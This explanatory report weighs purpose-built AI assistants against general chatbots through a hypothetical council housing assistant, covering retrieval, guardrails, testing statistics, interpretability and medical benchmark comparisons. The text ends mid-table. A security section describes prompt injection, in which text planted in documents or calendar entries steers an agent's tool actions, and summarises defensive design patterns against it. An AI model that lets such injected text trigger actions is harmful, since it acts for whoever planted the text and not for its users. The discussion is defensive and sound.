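# Purpose-built assistants and general chatbots: what organisations gain and lose in capability and control

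## What makes an assistant purpose-built

An AI assistant is a program that uses a language model to answer or act on requests made in ordinary language. The best-known assistants are general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which companies offer to the public for almost any request. An organisation can send its staff or customers to one of these, or it can set up a purpose-built assistant, which serves a stated task and a stated set of users and has limits on its subjects, documents or tools. Many purpose-built assistants run on the same models as the public chatbots, so much of the difference has to come from the rest of the system. People easily mistake the choice for one between large and small models.

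In a hypothetical example, an English council's housing office gets the same questions all week: who may join the waiting list for a council home, who repairs a broken boiler, and where a family can sleep tonight after an eviction. The council puts a housing-advice assistant on its website to answer them, though residents could also ask a public chatbot.

### The parts of an assistant

The model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and builds an answer by predicting one fragment at a time. Training can give it the council's rules only so far as they appeared in that text. Anything else it needs must be in the context, the text it receives each time it answers.

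Part of that context is a set of standing instructions, which the council writes once and the software places in front of every conversation. The council might instruct the model to answer questions about housing in the district, to rely on the passages supplied, and to give the housing office's telephone number when those passages do not answer the question. The last instruction is an example of abstention, which means declining to answer when the assistant lacks grounds to do so.

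The passages come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant text and the model then answers from it. A developer cuts the council's documents into short passages. A second, smaller program called an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The embedding model also turns each incoming question into a vector **q**, which the software compares with the vector **d** of each passage. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, **q**·**d** / (|**q**||**d**|), which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. The software then puts the highest-scoring passages into the model's context.

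Similarity alone is a poor guide to which document is in force. The council's old and new allocation policies will share most of their wording, so a question about the waiting list matches both. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) dealt with this kind of problem in GOV.UK Chat, an assistant for the government's guidance website. According to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the team reviewed every type of document on the site and created weights that rank current and relevant pages higher.

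The alternative to retrieval is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples from one task or field. Fine-tuning works well enough for tone and format, but the model would need more training each time a fact changed. *GOV.UK Chat*, an archived government case study, concludes from the early experiments that retrieval produced more accurate and relevant answers than fine-tuning would have, because the guidance changes so often.

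A tool is a function that the model can call to search, read, write or act in another system. The model produces a short structured request, such as the name of a repairs look-up and a job number, and the surrounding software runs the look-up and adds the result to the context. The developer decides which functions are available, so an assistant with no function for cancelling an application cannot cancel one, however the user words the request.

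Guardrails are checks outside the main model that block or change a request or an answer. Some match patterns, such as a National Insurance number in a resident's question, and others use a second model to classify the text. They run whether or not the main model follows its instructions, although classifiers also make mistakes. GOV.UK Chat has filters for personal data. In March 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords, said the team had also worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and the model's maker, Anthropic, on guardrails against malicious use (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

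The last component is the log, which records the question, the passages retrieved, the tool calls, the answer, and the versions of the model and instructions that produced it. ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), the international standard ISO/IEC 25059, describes a transparent system as one in which people can track data through each step and find a record of the decisions, exceptions and rules. According to the standard, this helps people investigate malfunctions. If a resident complains that the assistant told her she could not apply, staff can check the log to see whether retrieval fetched the wrong policy or the model misread the right one.

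A public chatbot has most of these parts as well. The company that runs it chooses them, and the council has little say.

### Five choices, changed one at a time

The council's assistant and the public chatbot differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference causes which effect. Five settings describe most of the difference. In the table, "frontier model" means one of the most capable language models available at a given date.

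| Choice | Housing assistant | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The council | The company that offers it |
| Model | A rented frontier model | A frontier model |
| Context | The council's instructions, the conversation, passages from its housing documents | The company's instructions, the conversation, whatever the user or a web search adds |
| Tools | Search of the housing documents | Web search, file reading, running code, links to other services |
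| Subjects | Housing in the district | Almost anything |

Suppose the council hands its assistant, otherwise unaltered, to a contractor who designs any further changes and runs it on the contractor's own machines. Residents would get the same answers, but the contractor would hold the logs, edit the instructions and decide when to switch the assistant off. The assistant would no longer be first-party, meaning designed and operated by the organisation that offers it. An assistant can still be first-party if its model is rented. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, Anthropic's model runs inside Amazon cloud accounts that GDS controls, and no data goes to Anthropic. The Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão, summarising *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a report for the European Data Protection Board's pool of experts, lists models as a service, off-the-shelf models and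 self-developed models. The council could operate its assistant with any of these.

The next variation restores the operator and replaces the frontier model with a small one, cheap enough for the council to run on its own modest hardware. The documents, the single search tool and the restriction to housing all stay, so the assistant is as narrow as before. It may do worse on a question that requires combining several rules, such as one from a man who works in the district, lives outside it and shares custody of a disabled child. The size of any drop would have to be measured, and it will depend on the two models and the date of the comparison.

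If a developer removes the retrieved passages from the context, the model will still produce a fluent account of how councils allocate homes, but it may describe a neighbouring council's rules. Adding documents can also cause errors. If the developer loads the whole council website, retrieval may return the minutes of a meeting at which councillors proposed a rule and then voted it down. GOV.UK Chat's operators exclude other departments' online services and external government sites, such as that of the Office for National Statistics. They have less control over the model's background knowledge. *GOV.UK Chat*, the transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes an instruction that asks the model to ignore its training data. The instruction doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so a developer has to test whether it works.

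Now suppose the council adds a tool that reads a resident's application in the housing register, and another that can withdraw it. The subject is still housing and the documents are the same. Until this change a bad answer was a wrong sentence, which a resident might act on or might check. With the second tool a mistake can cost a family its place on the list. (Some organisations use the word differently. In DBT Assist, an assistant at the UK's Department for Business and Trade, "Tools" are features that a user picks from the interface.)

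The remaining setting is scope, the set of requests an assistant is meant to answer or act on. If the council lets its assistant take questions about council tax but changes nothing else, the search still returns housing passages, and the model has to decline to answer or fall back on its training. Widening the scope therefore means changing the documents too, and often the tools. Narrowing the scope also requires a way to enforce it. An instruction may be enough when a user asks a stray question about parking and isn't trying to get around the limits. GDS uses question routing, which classifies what the user wants and directs the question to the most suitable kind of response.

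### A narrow system can hold a large model

An assistant can be narrow in scope without using a small model. GOV.UK Chat answers only from one website's guidance, but it uses frontier models. *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve*, daily.dev's summary of an article in *The Register*, names Anthropic's Claude among them.

A system built on a small model can still be very broad. Suppose a council officer downloads a small model to an office computer and connects it to the shared drive, the email system, a web browser and the payments ledger, with no restriction on subjects. The damage it could do depends on the accounts the officer connected. A weak model with permission to send payments may be worse than a strong one with the same permission, since it will probably misread more instructions.

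Both cases are possible because the limits sit in the software around the model. The five choices are still related. A small model may handle a long list of tools badly, and a council that cannot afford specialist hardware may be able to host only a small model itself. A first-party assistant can also be general in scope, as is CANChat, which the Canadian government built and operates for its own public servants. A claim that "our own assistant is safer" could therefore rest on who runs the assistant, the model's size or the assistant's limits, and evidence for one of these does not carry over to the others.

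### What capability and control mean

Engineers have standard definitions for several of the qualities at stake, and some of these are narrower than everyday speech.

Capability here means the range and difficulty of the tasks a system completes correctly. *Product quality model* (2023), ISO/IEC's general software standard 25010, uses the word only to open each definition ("capability of a product to…"). The closest quality it defines is functional suitability, which concerns how well a product's functions meet the stated and implied needs of its intended users under specified conditions. A housing assistant that answers every housing question correctly and refuses all others could get a perfect score for functional suitability, but it would still be far less capable than a public chatbot that gets a few of the housing questions wrong.

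Controllability has a narrower meaning in engineering. ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification, treats it as the property that "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". The system must present its states to the controller, and it must accept and carry out instructions that move it from one state to another. A control point is any part of the interface where someone can give such an instruction. In the housing assistant, one control point might be a switch that sends all new conversations to a human adviser, and the states would include answering, handed over and off.

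ISO/IEC 25059 divides the same idea according to who intervenes. User controllability is the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and promptly while the system is working. A resident who can stop an answer and ask for a human has some of this control. Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm, and a housing manager has some of it if they can take the assistant offline on a Sunday.

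Controllability here means how far those responsible can set, predict, check, change and stop what a system does, which is broader than the ability to intervene. It includes setting limits in advance and predictability. Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page for the standards committee, reproduces ISO/IEC's separate definition of predictability as a property that lets the people concerned make reliable assumptions about the output. Controllability here also includes an organisation's power to restrict risky activities, a sense of "control" that ISO/IEC expressly distinguishes from its own. With a meaning this broad, a system can do well on one element and badly on another, so the council might find its assistant easy to stop but hard to predict.

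ISO/IEC 25010 treats operability as a quality of the interface, and defines a product as operable if it has "functions and attributes that make it easy to operate and control". In this report, operability means how well an organisation can run, test, update, repair and switch off a system. This includes qualities that the standards list separately, such as modifiability and recoverability. A public chatbot may be pleasant to use and still give the council no way to repair a wrong answer about its waiting list.

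Understandability is how well users and operators can tell what a system is for, what it will do and why it gave an answer. The AI quality model has no characteristic of that name. The closest is transparency, the degree to which people receive appropriate information about the system, but a supplier can publish a lot of information that a tenant with an eviction notice may not understand. Explainability concerns the factors behind a result, so it covers only why a system gave an answer.

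Accountability has two meanings in the standards. arc42, a reference site on software quality, quotes the one in ISO/IEC 25010:2023, which is a security property: a product should allow people to trace actions uniquely to whoever performed them. ISO/IEC (2022), a vocabulary of trustworthiness, first defines accountability as a state related to an allocated responsibility, which may come from regulation, agreement or delegation. Accountability here draws on both meanings, so an identifiable party must explain an outcome and put it right, and must have the records to do so. Even a perfect log does not help the family that lost its place on the list unless someone has a duty to restore it, and that duty is hard to enforce without the log.

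The wording may still change. CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), the European version of a draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059, keeps the definition of user controllability, lists accountability under security, and adds qualities for AI services, including how far users can have a service customised. Voting on the draft has closed, and ISO's *Quality models for AI systems* lists the draft as the replacement for the 2023 edition.

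### Why organisations say they build their own

Builders give four main reasons for developing purpose-built assistants: data protection, fit to the task, cost and independence from suppliers. They are advocates for their projects, so their accounts are good evidence of their motives but much weaker evidence of results.

Data protection matters greatly where staff handle confidential papers. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes civil servants who work with material marked Official Sensitive and need confidence that the system treats uploaded documents properly. In Canada, the concern is also about jurisdiction. In the Government of Canada's *CANChat*, Joshua Turner, a data science manager at the government's shared IT agency, says the key consideration was sovereignty, meaning that Canadians should operate the system in Canada under Canadian law alone. This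 affects the choice of operator and where the model runs, but it is no reason to narrow the subjects the assistant covers, and CANChat's builders did not narrow them.

The reason to limit an assistant is to fit it to particular work. Dennen and Chernbumroong describe replacing a blank chat box with features for specific jobs, such as checking a submission before it goes to a minister. Turner points to requirements that commercial products seldom meet in full, including accessibility and Canada's official languages. Ingo Hinterding, head of development at CityLAB Berlin, which built the BärGPT assistant for the city's administration, makes the broadest claim. In *Why BärGPT Is an In-House Development*, Hinterding (2025) argues, "A tool that does everything usually does nothing particularly well," and points out that nobody edits videos in Excel. The analogy holds for interfaces and connections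 to office systems, but less well for the model, because the same language model can summarise a lease and draft a letter without being rebuilt.

The evidence on cost is thin. Hinterding reports that building BärGPT was faster and cheaper than adopting an assistant from another German state, but he does not compare it with paying for a public chatbot. The British and Canadian accounts also lack this comparison.

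Hinterding's main argument is independence. An organisation that relies wholly on outside products has to accept their prices, development priorities and availability. For him, digital sovereignty means being able to design, run and develop the technology oneself. The Government of Canada pursues a similar aim by offering several models, some of them built and hosted in Canada. The housing assistant would get only part of this benefit. The council owns the assistant's instructions, document store and list of tools, and no supplier can change its priorities for them. But it rents the frontier model, so it is still vulnerable if the supplier raises the price or withdraws the model, unless it has kept its system simple enough to move to another.

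## Why limits should make an assistant easier to understand, test and secure

Data protection and independence may be good reasons for a council to run its own assistant, but neither is evidence that its answers are right. The engineering case for a purpose-built assistant is that operators have less to test, secure and explain when it covers fewer subjects and uses fewer documents and tools. Some of this case follows from arithmetic or from the way software works, but the rest holds only under conditions that a real assistant may not meet.

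### Testing a bounded task

To test an assistant, the council needs questions and a way to mark the answers. For housing, its officers can draw a sample of questions like those residents will ask from years of emails and call notes, and the council's own policies settle most of the right answers. A public chatbot is much harder to test because requests range from tax returns to wedding speeches, and some, like the speeches, have no single correct answer.

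A good sample supports a numerical claim. Suppose the assistant answers each question wrongly with probability *p*, and that its failures are independent of one another. The chance that it gets *n* questions right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees a clean run can ask how high *p* could be before such a run became unlikely, and statisticians usually draw that line at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

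When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. If *n* independent, representative tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

If an assistant passes all 300 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. An assistant that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 about once in twenty attempts. If the council's assistant answers 40,000 questions a year, it could get a perfect test score and still give almost 400 wrong answers a year. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the council would need 3,000 tests without a failure, and someone who knows the housing rules would have to mark every one.

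The overall rate can also hide a dangerous weakness. If 2% of enquiries come from families with nowhere to sleep that night, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if the assistant answers all six correctly, its failure rate on such questions could be as high as 39%. (This uses the exact formula, because the rule of three is a poor approximation below about 30 tests.) The council should therefore test urgent questions separately and in much larger numbers, which it can do because housing has a fairly short list of emergencies.

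Test questions can easily lose their independence. A developer who writes 30 questions and rewords each of them ten times appears to have 300 tests, but if retrieval fetches the wrong policy for one wording, it will probably do so for the other nine. The real limit on the failure rate may then be closer to 3/30, or 10%. The same problem arises when developers correct a failure and rerun the old questions, because they have adjusted the system to those questions. They need new questions after each correction, and again after a change of model, instructions or documents.

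The hardest condition to meet is that the tests represent real use. When the government changes a benefit rule, residents start asking questions that no earlier sample contained. An open-ended assistant constantly receives new kinds of requests, so passing every test is little evidence of how it will handle requests outside the sample. Hostile users pose a different problem because they deliberately choose inputs that cause failures. A failure rate of one in a million ordinary questions offers little protection if an attacker can find the question that fails and send it repeatedly.

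A narrow scope helps with testing only if the assistant keeps to it. Residents will ask about parking whatever is written on the web page, so the test set should also include parking questions, with a polite refusal as the correct answer.

### Restricting what an assistant can do

Attackers don't choose their inputs at random, so the security argument for limits depends on making some failures impossible. The oldest such idea is least privilege, the principle that a program or user should have only the permissions the job requires. If the housing assistant can look up applications, the look-up should check who has logged in and return only that resident's record. The check runs in ordinary software, so a resident who gets the model to request a neighbour's file still won't receive it.

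In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) apply least privilege to agents, which are assistants that choose actions and carry them out with tools. They recommend that an agent never have more permissions than its user, and that developers cut its permissions further wherever possible. They also suggest limiting what the tools can do. For example, a standard command for finding files may be able to run code on the files it finds, so the agent could be given a replacement that only searches.

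Least privilege limits the damage an agent can do but leaves it open to prompt injection, in which text in a document or a user's message acts as an instruction the developer never intended. A booking assistant with the same permissions as its user can still go wrong because of text someone else put in a calendar entry.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that, with the current kind of language model, developers cannot reliably guarantee that general-purpose agents are safe from prompt injection. Training a model to resist injected instructions, or adding a second model to detect them, makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Asking users to confirm every action is unreliable because tired people approve things they shouldn't. A general agent also needs powerful tools and has to read whatever its task turns up, so its developer can't work out in advance which text might lead to which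 action.

The developer of an application-specific agent can work out which actions it needs and which sources it will read, because the job determines both. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns that enforce this rule to different degrees.

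The strictest design is the action selector. The model turns a resident's request into one of a fixed list of actions, such as displaying the repairs number or a link to the application form. It never receives the result of the action, so nothing in the result can influence it. However, the assistant cannot respond usefully to a request that the developers did not foresee.

In another pattern, plan-then-execute, the model commits to a sequence of tool calls before it reads any outside material. If a housing officer asks the assistant to email the day's appointments to her manager, the model plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the manager's address. Text in the calendar can't add a step, although it can still change what the email contains. In a more elaborate version, the model writes a short computer program for the task, which ordinary software then runs.

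Two of the patterns split the work between models. In the dual-model design, the model with tools never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second model without tools. Conventional software stores the second model's results in named variables, which the first model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents. The map-reduce design gives each document to a separate model, which may return only a very restricted result, such as a number or a yes or no. A malicious document can then falsify its own result but not the others.

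The sixth pattern, context minimisation, removes the user's message after the model has converted it into a query. The model that writes the reply receives only the query and the result, so the user's original wording can't steer the reply.

These protections make the assistant less useful, as the case studies show. In one, a chatbot answers questions from medication leaflets. In the more secure design, the model finds the relevant passage and the software displays it unaltered. Every word on the screen comes from the leaflet, but the user has to interpret it, and the search may still miss a relevant warning. In another case study, a furniture shop wants its chatbot to stick to furniture. A classifier that accepts or rejects whole messages will let through a message that is only partly about furniture. A list of approved requests is stricter, but it also blocks reasonable requests that are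 not on it.

As the booking example shows, limiting an agent's subjects does little for security by itself. An agent that accepts only booking requests is as exposed as before when the request is about a booking. The protection comes from controlling which text can lead to which action, and this works whether the model is large or small. Knowing where the documents come from also helps. The furniture shop writes its own, so injected text is less likely to appear in them, and if it does, the shop can probably find out which employee put it there.

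The core of this argument is sound, since no wording can make an assistant call a function that doesn't exist. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assess their ten cases by reasoning about designs, which can't show how often developers draw the boundaries correctly or how much usefulness customers lose. They also recommend combining patterns, because no single pattern covers every threat. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of software patterns for agents, also combines defences. It uses a scanner for suspicious input with restricted tools and an audit trail, and lists the scanner's false alarms as a drawback for usability.

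As long as the housing assistant can only search published documents, most of its security comes from having no dangerous tools. Once it can withdraw applications, the council also needs the patterns.

### Tracing an answer and understanding a model

Limits make it much easier to understand how an AI system produced a particular answer, but they hardly help anyone understand how the model inside it works.

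The council's log already records the passages, routes and tool calls behind each answer. A narrow assistant has few of each, so staff can investigate a complaint in minutes. The company behind a public chatbot could do the same with its own logs, but the council can't read those.

A trace, however, shows which passages the model received but not how it used them, and a model can cite one rule while stating another. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that such attribution is hard to make robust, and that users stop checking sources when checking becomes tedious. In their leaflet example, links to the source don't guarantee a correct answer even when nobody is attacking the system. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, add that references can increase misplaced trust, because readers assume that the chatbot has already done the checking. The housing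 assistant should therefore display the rule beside the answer, so that a resident can compare them without following a link.

Understanding the model would mean explaining what its weights do. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and an instruction to discuss only housing changes none of them. In an ordinary "dense" model, nearly all the weights are non-zero, and the same weight can take part in many unrelated computations.

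In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the model itself easier to read. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks that each required the model to choose between two possible continuations. One task was to decide whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark.

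For each task, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its error at a fixed level. They called what remained a circuit and counted the connections in it. Circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that were about as good at predicting code in general.

Some of the circuits are small enough for a person to follow completely. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early layer detects a quotation mark and its type, and a later layer copies the type from the opening mark. The researchers tested such explanations by altering parts of the model. It could still do the task when they froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed when they removed the circuit and kept the rest.

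Another circuit shows how this kind of knowledge could improve testing. It determines how many brackets should close a Python list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and lead the model to close a nested list wrongly. The model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability. Even a large test set would have missed the fault if it contained only short lists.

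Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same capability, both in training and in use, and they consider sparse models unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number constant made the model easier to interpret but less capable. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improved both interpretability and capability. The sparse models were therefore not easier to interpret because they were small, and a small dense model on the council's own computer would not share this advantage.

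The tasks were also far easier than a question about housing law. The researchers interpreted just three circuits by hand, taking about a working day on each, and they acknowledge that more complex behaviour may resist simple description. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the result to single weights. In the sparse models it covers, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, which is far from true of the dense models. This makes the original finding more credible, but the work still concerns small research models.

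Gao and colleagues see one way narrowness could help. They suggest training a sparse model alongside a dense one and linking the two only for an important class of behaviour, such as refusal or deception, so that researchers have less to explain. In early trials on two simple coding tasks, they changed a feature in the sparse model, carried the change over to the dense model and saw its output shift in the expected direction. If this works on larger models, a council might one day get an explanation of why its assistant refuses certain questions. For now, it can trace what the assistant does but can't see how the underlying model produces its answers.

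### Many specialised systems or one general one

The engineering arguments are part of a longer debate about whether advanced AI should consist of many bounded systems or a few general ones. Earlier writers on superintelligence usually imagined a single rational agent pursuing its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of AI as a growing collection of services. He described agents as "a class of service-providing products" (quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Comprehensive AI Services*) and thought that progress in AI need not depend on them. On this view, developers can leave out the ability to act independently where a task doesn't need it.

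Drexler published the report a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. A single model can now do work that he might have expected to require many separate services. His idea still describes the housing assistant quite well, because the council turns a very general model into one bounded service.

Ghosh and colleagues criticise the general chatbot more directly. They argue that it gives one confident answer where a search engine would show several sources, and that people who rely on it gradually lose the skill of weighing evidence. They would prefer AI to come in separate components with explicit inputs and outputs. An organisation could then audit one component without having to audit the whole system, replace it if it worked badly, and depend less on any single supplier.

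Ghosh and colleagues expressly leave customer-service bots and other narrow assistants out of their analysis, so their criticism doesn't show that the council's assistant would be better. Some of it applies to the council's assistant too, because it also answers in fluent prose and gives one answer at a time. By their reasoning, residents might be better served by an eligibility form that lists each rule and shows whether they meet it. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that modular systems will reproduce the harms of today's chatbots if they depend on the same few suppliers of computing power, and the council rents its model from one of the largest AI companies.

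*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Nvidia researchers, argues for specialising the model too. It counts a model as small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than ten billion weights. Its main argument is that an agent uses only a small part of what a large model can do. Developers write long instructions to restrict a general-purpose model to a few repetitive jobs, such as extracting a date or filling in a tool request, and a small model fine-tuned for those jobs would be enough. The paper estimates that a model with seven billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can also retrain a small model overnight when a requirement changes.

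In the paper's conversion method, the organisation records its agent's calls to the large model, removes personal data, groups the calls into recurring tasks and fine-tunes a small model for each. The paper gives 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb. With 40,000 questions a year, the housing assistant would collect 10,000 in about three months, although rare kinds of enquiry would take far longer.

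Nvidia has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells chips that run models of all sizes, and the paper's evidence includes Nvidia's own small models and its software for serving them. A footnote attributes the views to the researchers alone, and they present objections to their position. They concede that cost is an open question, because a central service can keep its machines busier than a small operator can, and because an organisation that hosts its own model has to pay people to maintain it.

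One of their arguments for predictability is weaker than it looks. They say that a model trained on a single output format will make fewer formatting mistakes, which matters when other software has to read the output. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that developers can enforce a format on a language model's output as it is generated. Commercial suppliers already offer this for their large models, so the council can have reliable formatting and keep its frontier model.

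The main objection to specialised models is that general ones take over their work. A larger model of the same generation has learned more about language and the world, which should help it even on a narrow task. The Nvidia researchers reply that fine-tuning can close the gap, that small models can use more computation on each answer, and that a well-designed agent breaks problems into steps too simple for general knowledge to matter. Whether these replies hold depends on measured scores and on whether the task can be divided into such steps. The resident who works in the district, lives outside it and shares custody of a disabled child, for example, has a problem whose parts affect each other.

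One compromise is to combine small and large models. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends using small models by default and a large one for difficult reasoning, long documents and judgements that affect safety. The council would then also have to test the component that decides which model handles each question, because an error there could send a difficult question to a small model.

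In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern challenges limits on action. He defines a tool AI as one that only provides information for people to use as they see fit, and an agent AI as one that acts for itself. His economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it improves. If a human step takes a fraction *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. Suppose an officer's approval takes eight of the ten minutes needed to process a housing application. An assistant that did everything else instantly would make the process only 1.25 times as fast, and the council would be under pressure to drop the approval.

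Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to examine, when to consult outside sources and how long to spend on a problem should learn more than one that passively receives its inputs. He gives a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can refrain from acting when action doesn't help. As he says, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to refrain, and enough time ahead of it for the gains from experimenting to make up for the losses. A housing office can hardly let an assistant learn by experimenting on real applications.

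Even if the proof holds, it concerns only capability. An agent that is able to refrain may still act at the wrong moment, and its operators have to test and guard each additional action it can take. The claim that general models absorb specialised ones also concerns only capability. If a frontier model answers housing questions better than any specialist model, the council can put the frontier model inside its limited assistant, so the claim is no reason to remove the limits.

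The commercial pressure that Gwern describes is harder to answer. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, likewise observes that AI companies build agents because customers want them. Keeping a human in charge may not be a lasting solution either, since Gwern expects people to check a tool's answers less carefully as they come to trust it.

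Soon after the council launched the assistant, residents who could ask it how to join the waiting list would want it to fill in the form, then submit it and chase the reply. Each request is reasonable, but each needs another tool, so the council would have to repeat its tests and review the assistant's permissions every time it agreed to one.

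## Specialised tools and small models compared with frontier models

A council that limits its assistant to housing still has to choose whether to rent a frontier model, buy a product from a company that specialises in housing, or host a small model itself. Researchers compare such options by asking each the same questions. The scores show which option did better on those questions, but researchers can seldom tell why, because commercial products differ in several ways at once.

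### Two medical studies with opposite winners

Medicine has the most evidence, but the findings conflict. In the summer of 2026, two teams published tests of OpenEvidence, an assistant for doctors that draws on the medical literature and gives references. One team found it worse than the leading general models, and the other found it better.

In *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath (2026) reports a result unfavourable to specialised tools. He and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all three with access to search tools. They used 500 questions from MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam; 500 from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations; and 100 queries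 that clinicians had typed into the hospital's own GPT service during routine care.

EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini led on the public set of exam questions with 97.4%, while the medical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 89.6% and 88.4%. The two tools were much further behind the leader on HealthBench, the other public set, where GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3%, Claude 77.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

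Twelve physicians scored the answers to the clinicians' own queries from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears above search results, averaged 3.27, about the same as the two clinical products. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the two clinical products.

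The team added the physicians after the first version of the paper, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only judge of the HealthBench answers. One of the journal's reviewers called this circular because OpenAI had made the test, the judge and one of the top-scoring models. The team then replaced the judge with a panel of GPT, Gemini and Claude. The reviewer pointed out that the panel was still marking its own answers, and the team agreed to treat the physicians' scores as the main evidence. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a published critique that also questions the conclusion because the benchmarks were limited in scope.

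The physicians' scores have weaknesses too. On individual answers, the physicians agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. Their scores were usually within one point of each other, but that is a low bar on a four-point scale. The averages are steadier because each system received 300 ratings. Vishwanath attributes OpenEvidence's result to poor communication because its lowest score was for clarity. His team's tally of the physicians' written comments suggests that missing information may also have contributed. Among the comments on low-scoring answers, 12 described OpenEvidence as leaving out information that mattered for safety, against two to four for each general model. But the comments were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards, so the tally is at most a hint. The team found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or hallucinations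 (made-up statements).

UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, while the general models and OpenEvidence refused 1% to 3%. A refusal leaves the doctor without an answer, but it may be the right response when the product's library has nothing on the subject, and the doctor can look elsewhere.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. The study compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. The general models could again search the web. Each of 149 physicians saw pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, with the names of the systems hidden, and chose the better answer or called it a tie.

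The main measure was the win difference, which is wins minus losses, divided by total comparisons. For example, a system that wins 40 of 100 comparisons, loses 15 and ties 45 has a win difference of 25 percentage points. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 points, Claude and Gemini scored near zero, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and, by the widest margin, the quality of its sources.

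OpenEvidence had a moderate lead in accuracy. Physicians preferred it to Claude in 38% of comparisons, and the rest were ties or losses. When Feng and colleagues counted only the cases where a physician called one answer "much better", the win difference for accuracy fell to 9.6 points. With all preferences counted, the difference was 33.8 points among physicians who already had OpenEvidence accounts and 22.6 among those who did not, so familiarity may explain part of the lead but probably not all of it.

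Physicians also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. When it wrote the longer one, its win difference was about zero. A developer could probably have improved its result just by asking for fuller answers. OpenEvidence, however, stayed ahead even when its answer was shorter.

A third of the physicians saw the citations as well as the text. In this group, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy grew to 35.7 points, and its lead in source quality grew from 38.8 to 59.3. Better references are a legitimate advantage for a doctor who wants to check a claim. But they may also have revealed which answer came from OpenEvidence, or made the same text more persuasive, an effect Ghosh and colleagues warn about.

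| | Vishwanath | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Researchers at NYU Langone | University researchers designed and analysed it; OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the physicians |
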